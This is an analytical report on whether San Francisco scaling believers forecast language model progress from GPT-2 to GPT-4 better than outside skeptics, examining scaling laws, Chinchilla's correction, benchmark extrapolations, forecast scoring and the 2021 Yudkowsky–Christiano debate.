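# Did Bay Area scaling believers predict language model progress better than outside skeptics? The record from GPT-2 to GPT-4

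## Who the two sides were and what each claimed

The scaling debate, at its height between 2019 and 2023, was over whether language models (programs that learn to predict text) would keep gaining abilities if their developers did little more than make them larger. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the GPT series of models, bet that they would. Many academic and industry researchers expected the gains to run out. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, claimed in *Situational Awareness* that the believers had been right. He wrote that a few hundred people, "most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs", understood where the technology was heading. By his account, others had called them crazy, but they "trusted the trendlines" and so correctly predicted the advances of the previous few years. He counted himself among them.

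Aschenbrenner wanted governments and investors to see how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work a person can, might arrive. Fortune (2025) compared his essay's ambition to that of George Kennan's "Long Telegram", the cable that alerted Washington to the Soviet threat. His claim that a few hundred people had been right before was meant to help persuade readers, since a good record can impress those who cannot judge the technical argument. Aschenbrenner did add that whether these people are right about the next few years "remains to be seen". But his introduction names none of them as forecasters and lists none of their forecasts, so readers who want to check the record have to find it themselves.

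### The models and the vocabulary

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and researchers usually measure a model's size by how many parameters it has. In pretraining, developers run the network on a very large body of text, compare its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjust the parameters to improve the predictions. The amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

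Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word. It is the average over a long text of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss on a word is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.30 if the model gave it one tenth. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss, called perplexity. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely words.

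A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a score, and that score can move quite differently from the loss. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the OpenAI post that announced GPT-2, gives results on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. GPT-2's perplexity was 8.6, far below the previous record of 99, but its accuracy was 63%, only modestly above the previous record of 59%. Humans scored above 95%. The two earlier records may belong to different systems, so this comparison is rough.

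| Model | Announced | Parameters | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | undisclosed | no estimate given |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | undisclosed | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The compute figures are estimates by Epoch AI, an outside research group that tracks AI training runs, and Aschenbrenner reproduced them in the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size, training compute, data or training method. If Epoch's figures are about right, GPT-4 used between 2,000 and 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2 (Aschenbrenner puts the low end at 3,000).

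The table includes ChatGPT because of its effect on the public. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a sibling of InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, and gave it a conversational format. It was the first language model that a great many people used, though it was not a jump in scale comparable to GPT-3 or GPT-4. So a prediction of rapid progress made in 2023 deserves much less credit than the same prediction made in 2019.

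### Three claims inside one hypothesis

Believers summed up their position as the scaling hypothesis, which holds that more parameters, data and compute, with little change of method, yield more general ability. The hypothesis includes at least three claims, and someone can accept one without the others.

- The loss claim: larger models, given more data and compute, keep getting better at predicting text.
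- The abilities claim: as they do, they keep acquiring abilities that people find useful.
- The AGI claim: the same process reaches human-level AI soon.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, had already cited evidence for the loss claim in 2020, pointing to work showing that loss falls along a smooth trend as models grow (Brown, Mann et al., 2020). By 2023, OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss on a body of code from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, with a formula discussed in the next section. Someone could accept all of this and still expect little of the models, because a program might get better at guessing the next word by picking up style and stock phrases without ever learning to add.

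OpenAI's early statements about abilities were more tentative than Aschenbrenner's retelling suggests. In the GPT-2 post, the company hypothesised that scores in question answering, summarisation and translation would rise with more compute and data, and it credited others with similar hypotheses. Brown and colleagues called it "plausible" that in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, would improve with scale as strongly as loss had. They tested this with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. It answered 64.3% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, with no examples and 71.2% with a few dozen, which matched or beat systems trained specially for the task. It still struggled with ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Three years later, in the report that announced its successful loss forecast, OpenAI wrote that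 "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

Aschenbrenner based his AGI claim on the growth of "effective compute", which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency (the same performance for less compute). He estimated that each was growing about threefold (half an order of magnitude) a year, and projected that effective compute would rise about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. He compared the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the step from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He concluded that another jump of that size should give models that can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

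Aschenbrenner's projection of compute extends measured trends, but his step from compute to PhD-level work rests on the school comparison, which he himself calls "highly imperfect". No one had a scale showing that a preschooler and a PhD are equally far from a high-school student, so the claim that equal increases in compute produce equal jumps in ability is a guess. Many people who accepted all the claims about loss and many of those about abilities disagreed with him here. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* described his view of AGI as a minority one within the industry, since most experts did not expect AGI to develop from today's language models.

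The words "with little change of method" are also open to dispute. Aschenbrenner credited algorithmic efficiency with one or two of the orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He also counted what he called "unhobbling," which included training on human feedback, prompting a model to reason step by step, and giving it tools. A skeptic who wrote in 2020 that size alone would not be enough could fairly call these changes of method. The best evidence against that reading is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which found that the model's exam results seemed to come mainly from pretraining. On multiple-choice questions, the version without human feedback did as well on average as the version with it. But OpenAI did not publish how pretraining had changed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from size.

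### Who counts as a believer, and who as a skeptic

In this report, a scaling believer is someone who argued in writing, before anyone knew the result, that larger language models would keep gaining abilities. This definition excludes some famous material. Aschenbrenner opens his first chapter with a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the models "just want to learn". Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded the rival laboratory Anthropic, later recalled Sutskever saying this around 2015. Sutskever may well have said it, but we can't score a remark recalled after the fact as a prediction.

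*The Scaling Hypothesis*, the believers' best-known essay, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, is dated 28 May 2020, the month of GPT-3's announcement, and responds to GPT-3. Branwen admits in it that the absence of diminishing returns came "to the surprise of most (including myself)". He therefore earns credit only for what he forecast after GPT-3, not for predicting GPT-3 itself. Aschenbrenner's essay appeared fifteen months after GPT-4, so on its own it is evidence only about his foresight for the years since.

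An outside skeptic is someone outside the circle around OpenAI, Anthropic and the rationalist community (a network of blogs and forums concerned with reasoning and the risks of AI) who argued publicly, before the result, that larger models would soon stop gaining important abilities. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner names three people whom events had proved wrong: Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor in New York; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist long at New York University; and Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. He chose them after the fact for their failed predictions, which suits his argument. Caplan hardly belongs on the list, because his bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029 was a forecast about one test and not a theory of scaling.

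The label "Bay Area" fits OpenAI's staff loosely and the independent forecasters badly. OpenAI worked from San Francisco, but Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, also listed Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore as an affiliation. Branwen was living well away from California in 2020, though biographical detail about him rests largely on his own word. He guards his privacy, and agreed to talk in person for *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* in 2024 only if neither audio nor video was released. Lukas Finnveden, who extrapolated benchmark scores from GPT-3 in late 2020, was attached around that time to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Daniel Kokotajlo worked for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, when he published his scenario of the coming years in August 2021, and joined OpenAI the year after.

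Some people outside the Bay Area also believed early on that more computing power would drive AI progress. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, was publishing dates for human-level AI on his blog around then, with a central estimate near 2028. Rich Sutton of the University of Alberta published *The Bitter Lesson* in March 2019, a month after GPT-2, and argued that general methods that exploit more computation had repeatedly beaten hand-built knowledge over seventy years. Neither man was forecasting the progress of language models, so neither meets the definition of a scaling believer on the strength of those texts. Legg reasoned from the growth of computing power in general, and Sutton has since criticized the idea that language models lead to human-level AI.

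Doubters worked in the Bay Area as well. François Chollet was an engineer at Google, which is based in Mountain View, when he argued in 2019 that skill at a task, which can come from enough training data, is different from intelligence. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, listed in a book that year several conceptual breakthroughs that he thought human-level AI still needed. Both were disputing the AGI claim. Bay Area researchers also doubted what scaling would let models do, which is more awkward for Aschenbrenner. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, Collin Burns and colleagues, most of them also at Berkeley, released MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems on which the best models scored about 5%. They wrote that "simply increasing budgets and model parameter counts will be impractical" for strong mathematical reasoning if the trends they saw continued. They too were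 extrapolating a trend, but by mid-2022 the best score was around 50%. Aschenbrenner quotes the passage as an example of misplaced doubt, though he thanks Burns at the front of the essay and elsewhere calls both Burns and Hendrycks friends.

"Bay Area" describes a network better than a place. Finnveden and Kokotajlo wrote from Europe or for European institutes, but they published on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, whose staff worked in Berkeley and whose readers included people at the AI labs.

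### What makes a forecast scorable

Scoring a forecast requires a date by which the event should happen, resolution criteria (rules fixed in advance for deciding whether it happened), and a probability, because "likely" can mean 55% to one reader and 95% to another. It also requires a baseline, which is what a sensible person with no special insight would have predicted.

Most of the statements quoted so far lack at least two of these. "We can expect performance to increase further", from the GPT-2 post, has a direction but no date, amount or probability. Aschenbrenner's claim that it is "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of AI researchers by 2027 has a date but no numerical probability. Forecasts for the MATH benchmark are a better example. In August 2021, professional forecasters gave a range for the best score by June 2022, and the actual score was far above the top of that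 range. The error is easy to see because the forecasters had specified a test and a date.

For events that either happen or don't, the usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Write the forecast as a probability *p* and the outcome as *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

$$(p - o)^2$$

and lower is better. Suppose the event happens. A forecaster who said 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and one who said 50% scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. If the event fails to happen, the 50% forecaster still scores 0.25 but the 90% forecaster scores 0.81. Confidence pays when it is right and costs a great deal when it is wrong.

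Under this rule, forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance and says 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she says 90% to look bold, it is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse.

One good score is weak evidence, since the bold forecaster in this example still beats the honest one six times in ten. Averages over many questions are much more informative, provided the questions are separate. Whether GPT-3 would outdo GPT-2 and whether GPT-4 would outdo GPT-3 are nearly the same question, and by the second, someone who simply repeated the earlier "yes" would have scored nearly as well as the strongest believer in scaling.

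## Forecasts read off scaling laws

A fitted curve is closer to a scorable forecast than most essays are, because it gives a number that can be checked against the next model. Most forecasters relied on the curve in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which measured how loss falls as models grow. The paper appeared in January 2020, four months before GPT-3.

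### Kaplan's fit and GPT-3

They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind the GPT series, with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Then they plotted the loss against the number of parameters *N*, the number of training tokens *D* and the compute *C*. As long as the other two quantities were not holding the model back, each plot followed a power law:

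$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \quad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}, \quad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The constants with the subscript *c* depend on how the researchers split the text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, which is a reduction of about 5% whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. A power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend.

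Kaplan and colleagues could vary the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 and change the loss only slightly. This is good evidence for the part of the scaling hypothesis that calls for "little change of method", but it is limited because the LSTM, an older design they also tried, kept up with transformers early in a passage and fell behind later in it. They saw no bend in the loss trend at the top of their range and wrote that larger models "will continue to perform better". They made this quantitative claim about loss before GPT-3.

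They also expected the law to fail somewhere. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss cannot fall to zero, and they had no theory to tell them where the line would stop. Two of their formulas contradicted each other at large scale, where the compute law gave a lower loss than the data law allowed. They put the crossing at about 10,000 petaFLOP-days of compute, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, and warned that each estimate of scale could be off by a factor of ten either way. (A petaFLOP-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.) They thought this point was many orders of magnitude away, but within months OpenAI had used 3,640 petaFLOP-days on GPT-3, more than a third of the estimated compute. A skeptic who read the believers' best paper closely in the summer of 2020 could have cited it as a reason to expect trouble soon.

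Brown and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to GPT-3 and 13 smaller models, the smallest with about 100,000 parameters. With *C* in petaFLOP-days, their fit was

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

For GPT-3, 3,640^(−0.048) is 0.675, which gives a loss of about 1.73. Ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 10%, to 1.55, because 10^(−0.048) is 0.895. Halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.048), or roughly two million, times the compute.

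If Epoch AI's estimates are right, GPT-4 used 25 to 130 times as much compute as GPT-3, and the same formula predicts that GPT-4's loss on the text used for GPT-3 would fall to between 1.37 and 1.48. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among, would fall from 5.7 for GPT-3 to between 4.0 and 4.4 for GPT-4. Someone who knew GPT-4's compute in 2020 could have calculated these figures, but could not have calculated that the model would pass a bar exam.

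Studies outside OpenAI have found similar exponents. In a survey of published fits, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that nearly every study that fitted a simple power law to loss and compute got a value near 0.05. That agreement makes the loss claim the best supported of the three. An exponent of 0.05 also means that each further 10% reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute as the last.

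### What Chinchilla corrected

Kaplan and colleagues also advised that, given ten times as much compute, developers should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In their formulas, loss falls faster with data than with parameters, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they favored larger models because these need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. OpenAI and its rivals followed the advice. GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher both trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG trained on slightly fewer.

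*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) corrected the earlier advice from Kaplan's team on how to divide compute between model size and training data. After training over 400 models at DeepMind, Hoffmann's team concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should roughly triple both. They traced the earlier error to two causes. The first involved the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which developers lower near the end of training to reduce the loss. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run and taken the losses of shorter runs from the middle of longer ones, before the rate had dropped, so models trained on less text looked worse than they would have with their own schedule. The second was that many of Kaplan's models were very small, under 100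 million parameters, and the trend in the best achievable loss curves slightly as models grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as a sum:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, their estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have on this text. The other terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and by training on too little text. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already split loss into a fixed floor and a part that falls as a power law. To test the formula, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The table shows the formula's predicted loss for both models and their scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

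| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Loss from the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

The predicted loss falls by only 3%, yet the benchmark score rises by more than seven points. Part of the gain may come from a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), since the DeepMind team changed that too. But the floor of 1.69 makes up most of the loss, and the part above it falls by almost a fifth. Looking only at the loss above the floor also makes the figure of two million less discouraging. For models with the right balance of size and data, that part shrinks as compute to the power −0.154, so halving it takes about 90 times the compute. Both figures are correct, and which one a writer quotes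 depends a good deal on their side of the debate.

The loss claim survived Chinchilla, and the older law had, if anything, been too pessimistic. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculated that the new recipe cuts the compute needed for the same loss by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. The contradiction that Kaplan's team had found also largely disappears, because it came from training larger models on too little text. However, OpenAI's published recipe was off by this much for two years and the correction came from a London laboratory, which counts against the idea of a uniquely well-informed circle in San Francisco.

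### From loss to test scores

Skeptics doubted forecasts of loss less than they doubted that lower loss would bring better results on real tasks. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote that researchers would need to check this, and that a smooth loss curve may hide sudden changes in capability. Two people on LessWrong tried to forecast results on real tasks from the same public data, the scores of GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions, and reached rather different conclusions.

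*Predictions for GPT-N*, from the summer of 2020, examines how scores on 63 benchmarks change with the number of parameters. The author formally compared trends for a few benchmarks and judged the rest by eye. Scores on trivia, grade-school science and several reading tests rose in a straight line, and scores on arithmetic and anagrams rose faster. Scores on translation and on around ten benchmarks, including HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a description of an everyday event) and PIQA (everyday physical know-how), seemed to be levelling off. The author concluded that about half the skills would probably not improve much in larger models, and warned that extrapolating that far from eight data points was dangerous.

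For two years the author seemed to be right about HellaSwag. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 78.9%, Gopher 79.2%, Megatron-Turing 80.2% and Chinchilla 80.8%, so models up to three times the size of GPT-3 and a better training recipe had added only about two points. GPT-4 then scored 95.3%. The comparison is loose because GPT-4 had ten worked examples in its prompt, but GPT-3.5 scored 85.5% with the same help. Readers had also objected at the time that a percentage has to flatten as it nears 100, and that GPT-3 was already close to human scores on some of the "flat" tests.

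Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, published a few months later, plotted scores against loss on a logarithmic scale instead of against model size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed, so the small models were unusually good for their size. A plot against size therefore makes further growth look less useful than it is. Finnveden stated his assumption that a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on less will do equally well on tests if they predict text equally well.

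He then put all the tests on one scale by subtracting the score expected from random guessing and dividing by the difference between the maximum possible score and the guessing score. On a hypothetical four-choice test with a maximum of 95%, a score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 0.5. The maximum was often a guess. Where he had a human score, he assumed a maximum about 5% above it, and for translation he picked a number somewhat arbitrarily. He grouped the tests into 11 categories and gave each equal weight. Without this grouping, the ten arithmetic tests would have dominated the average and produced a sharp upturn at the end.

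He drew two kinds of line through these points: straight lines and S-shaped curves (sigmoids), which rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. He thought the straight lines would be too optimistic above 90%. The S-curves were his median guess, and he expected them to be too cautious if anything, because the data looked quite straight so far. He drew no line for ANLI, an inference test on which GPT-3 scored poorly, because it fitted neither pattern. He drew only S-curves for arithmetic and word-scrambling, where scores had stayed near zero and then risen sharply.

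Finally, he converted loss into compute and money. He used Kaplan's formula for models short of data, because he knew that the compute law and the data law contradicted each other and expected the data law to hold beyond about a trillion parameters. He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of around $1 billion in 2020 prices. He would be "somewhat surprised" if a hundredfold increase were enough, and thought near-perfect scores more likely than not after an increase of 100,000 to a million times. An increase that large would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices, but he expected better software and cheaper hardware to reduce this to between $1 billion and $10 billion over the following five to ten years.

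His forecast is more specific than almost anything else written on the subject in 2020, because it gives an expected score in each category for any amount of compute. It gives no dates, and its only probability is "more likely than not", so no one can compute a Brier score for it. It mostly addresses the abilities claim. He thought a model that mastered these tests could readily take over tasks such as customer service and routine research assistance, but would probably still be much worse than people at many important things.

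### How the extrapolation held up

PaLM provided a fair first test of Finnveden's curves in April 2022, because he had fitted them only to the GPT-3 models, before Google built PaLM. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, he reported that its average score fell right on the trend. Common-sense reasoning and reading were on their curves. SuperGLUE, a group of language-understanding tests, was above its curve, while question answering, sentence completion and the Winograd tests (working out what a pronoun refers to) were below theirs. Finnveden did not rely much on the average, because he had chosen its weights arbitrarily. He also pointed out that two years of better algorithms should have lifted PaLM above the old line, so landing exactly on it was slightly disappointing.

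By then the Chinchilla paper had been out for about a week. In the comments under his post, Finnveden explained that its correction to the scaling laws moved forecasts of human-level AI in opposite directions, depending on the method. Anyone who extended benchmark trends should now expect progress sooner, since each score would take less compute. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had based one estimate in her model of AI timelines on the number of synapses in the human brain. That fixed the number of parameters in advance, and a network of that size now needed far more text. A rerun of that part of her model, posted in the comments, raised the median compute estimate about 300-fold (2.5 orders of magnitude), which pushed AGI further off.

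Finnveden revisited the question in May 2023, after the releases of Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. PaLM-2 repeated PaLM's pattern, although he had to rely on a leaked report of its size and on scores from prompts with one worked example. For GPT-4, OpenAI had published results on only 4 of the more than 20 benchmarks in his original set.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4's score | Against Finnveden's curve |
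|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (AI2 Reasoning Challenge) | Grade-school science | 96.3% | Above |
| HellaSwag | Everyday events | 95.3% | On it |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 87.5% | Below |
| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | 80.9 (F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer) | Below |

On average GPT-4 was on trend, but several things weaken this as confirmation of the forecasts. There were only four tests, and two were nearly saturated, so a forecast could not miss by much on them. GPT-4's position on the horizontal axis came from Epoch's estimate of its compute. Finnveden had also moved the axis from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's and refitted the curves with PaLM included, so GPT-4 tested his method and not the exact lines of 2020. He thought GPT-4 might be slightly under trend, given its fine-tuning (extra training after pretraining) and the improvements in algorithms.

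A commenter objected to S-curves altogether, because a sigmoid uses the speed at which a score rises from chance to determine how fast it will approach its maximum, and there is no particular reason to link the two. Finnveden had already conceded in 2022 that his choice of curve was "never that well-motivated".

Even so, the result is evidence against the view that progress on tests would stall soon after GPT-3. It is equally evidence against the expectation, held by some believers, that GPT-4 would score well above the trend line, at least on these tests. Finnveden's averages, by design, do not show the abilities that did jump off the trend.

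Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested the idea on a larger set of past results, covering 36 model sizes from 11 families and five orders of magnitude of compute. The scores came from MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks. The researchers estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, hid the larger models' scores, fitted S-curves to the rest and compared the predictions with the hidden scores. Predictions of overall benchmark scores missed by an average of 6 percentage points for models with ten times the compute of those used for fitting, and the error grew as the gap in compute widened.

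Performance on single tasks was harder to predict. The error was under 10% for more than half of them, but some predictions missed badly, especially on multiple-choice tasks. The predictions still beat chance and a simple baseline that used each task's average score. The method also works only once scores have begun to rise, because scores from small models stuck near chance don't show how performance will improve.

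This evidence supports the abilities claim for broad averages and modest extrapolations. But the Epoch researchers ran their back-test in June 2023, when everyone knew that scores had kept rising, and they could choose a type of curve that fit the data. They showed that someone could have forecast these averages from compute. Finnveden had tried to do so in advance, which deserves more credit even though his numbers were rougher. Epoch also made one real forecast, that BIG-Bench scores could pass a human level of 80% at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of efficiently used compute, with about a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

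### What OpenAI predicted before GPT-4 was finished

OpenAI made its own forecasts inside the company, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes two of them. One is the loss forecast mentioned earlier, for OpenAI's internal codebase, which the company had kept out of the training data. Its researchers trained the smaller models in the same way as GPT-4 and fitted

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where *b* is negative and *c* is the irreducible loss. They made the prediction shortly after the main run began and used no partial results from it. GPT-4's final loss landed very close to the curve. Extending a line across four orders of magnitude and hitting the target is the most impressive single result for the loss claim. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* cites it as proof that scaling laws allow "accurate capability prediction", which goes too far, because this curve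 predicted loss and nothing else.

OpenAI's other forecast did concern an ability. HumanEval is a set of 164 small programming problems, and the score is the share of a model's attempts that pass the tests. From models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the researchers found that

$$-E[\log(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where *E* is the average over problems, and α and *k* are positive constants. A steady decline on the left can mean a dramatic rise in the pass rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a small model passes 10% of the time on every problem. The left side is then 2.30. If a thousandfold increase in compute cuts this to a tenth, 0.23, the pass rate becomes 79%.

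The researchers divided most of the HumanEval problems into six groups by difficulty and registered their predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The report shows the result only for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It describes the other predictions as almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. On HumanEval as a whole, GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the problems, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5.

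These are the only forecasts in this part of the record with a registered number for an ability and a result that followed. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for the registration, since the company published the predictions together with the outcomes and chose which to show. The selection of problems matters even more. To estimate a pass rate, the researchers needed every model, including the small ones, to solve each problem at least once in many tries, and they set aside the 15 hardest problems. The method could therefore forecast how much more reliable GPT-4 would be on problems that OpenAI's smaller models already solved occasionally, but it gave no forecast for problems those models never solved.

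## Whether anyone foresaw the particular abilities

Much of the surprise at GPT-3 and GPT-4 was over tasks that smaller models had been unable to do. People who predicted between 2019 and 2023 that larger models would be better in general were right, but very few people publicly predicted what the models would be better at.

| Ability | First clear result | Dated public forecast that named it beforehand |
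|---|---|---|
| Few-shot (in-context) learning | GPT-3, May 2020 | None known |
| Arithmetic | GPT-3, May 2020 | None known; Finnveden's curves came afterwards |
| Writing working code | Codex, mid-2021 | None known; OpenAI's HumanEval forecast came afterwards |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Google, early 2022 | Kokotajlo, August 2021 |
| Passing professional exams | GPT-4, March 2023 | None known for a named exam before ChatGPT |

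Codex is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on public code. The 2019 GPT-2 post named question answering, summarisation and translation, but GPT-2 could already do all three badly, so OpenAI was forecasting improvement, not a new ability. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted scores on benchmarks of exam-style questions, and their predictions were too low. Kokotajlo's scenario is the clear exception, because it described models reasoning in steps some months before Google researchers published their results. "None known" refers only to public writing, and staff at the laboratories may have made private forecasts that outsiders can't check.

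### GPT-3's arithmetic

Brown and colleagues tested models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on ten kinds of arithmetic. Each kind had 2,000 randomly generated problems, and only exact answers counted. They also asked the models to restore distorted versions of 10,000 common English words. These are some of the scores, in percent, when the prompt included worked examples.

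| Task | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 9 | 12 | 56 | 100 |
| Three-digit addition | under 1 | under 1 | 8 | 80 |
| Removing symbols inserted between letters | 7 | 11 | 27 | 67 |
| Easier anagrams | 13 | 19 | 26 | 40 |
| Reversing a word | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |

Suppose a forecaster in early 2020 had seen only the models up to 6.7 billion parameters. All of them scored under 1% on three-digit addition, across a fifty-fold range of size, so the forecaster would have had no trend to extrapolate. Most of the word puzzles would have been easier to forecast because scores improved steadily with size. Only the scores on the inserted-symbols task curved sharply upward. No model could reverse a word, and the forecaster could not have told from the scores when one would.

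The arithmetic was probably not memorised. The researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17 of them, and the model's mistakes included failing to carry a one. But OpenAI's second-largest model was one-thirteenth the size of its largest, so the jump in accuracy looks more sudden than it would have if the company had trained a few sizes in between.

### The argument over GPT-3 in 2021

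In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two well-known members of the rationalist community, argued over whether anyone could have predicted GPT-3's abilities from smooth curves. Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thought AI might advance abruptly and with little warning. Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI while it was developing GPT-3, expected progress to follow trends that people could extend. Branwen and others joined the debate on LessWrong.

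A commenter on Christiano's side pointed to Penn Treebank, a collection of text on which researchers had tracked perplexity for years. GPT-3's result was on or slightly ahead of the trend, so a competent observer in 2018 could have expected it. Branwen replied that nobody cared about a number so hard to interpret. He asked for a link to anyone who had said in 2018 that a model with 1.5 billion parameters would behave as GPT-2 did, and that few-shot learning would follow with another tenfold increase. The commenter had none, but reasonably answered that people rarely make predictions that specific, and that failing to predict an ability counts against a theory only if its supporters had predicted something else.

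Another participant explained what was missing by comparing language models with programs that play the board game Go. Go programs and human professionals both have ratings, so if the programs' ratings rise steadily, anyone can estimate when they will start to beat professionals. Language models were also improving steadily, but nobody knew at what perplexity a model would be able to add, or would be good enough to sell.

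One commenter was harsher, arguing that predicting abilities from scale would be enormously valuable for safety and profit, so if the people who trusted trends had not done it, their method probably could not do it. That inference is reasonable for people who publish on forums but weaker for OpenAI, which had reasons to keep good forecasts to itself. The same commenter allowed that OpenAI had in effect predicted large general gains by paying for them.

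Yudkowsky did not claim that he could have done better. He thought the future was mostly hard to predict, and that Christiano's side was too confident it was orderly. When pressed for a forecast, he guessed that a network of about GPT-3's size could translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker once somebody found the right way to train it, but he gave no date. Christiano did not find the idea surprising and asked for examples of bad translations that the future system would fix, so that they could check his prediction. Christiano offered forecasts for benchmarks and industries, and dismissed the sudden jumps in Branwen's examples as "basically measurement artifacts". The two eventually agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

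Yudkowsky had the better argument on the narrow question. The scaling curves predicted GPT-3's perplexity and could have roughly predicted its average scores, but nobody had used them to predict that it could do three-digit addition. Yudkowsky's own view didn't predict this either. Christiano's remark about measurement was the more interesting contribution, and academic researchers pursued the same idea, apparently independently, about eighteen months later.

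### What the believers conceded

By 2022 some of the strongest believers in scaling had acknowledged the problem in writing. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reported that loss on a broad body of text falls predictably, while specific abilities arrive unpredictably. The whole team worked at Anthropic and included Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who had produced the scaling laws and GPT-3. If a private method for predicting specific abilities existed, they would probably have known it.

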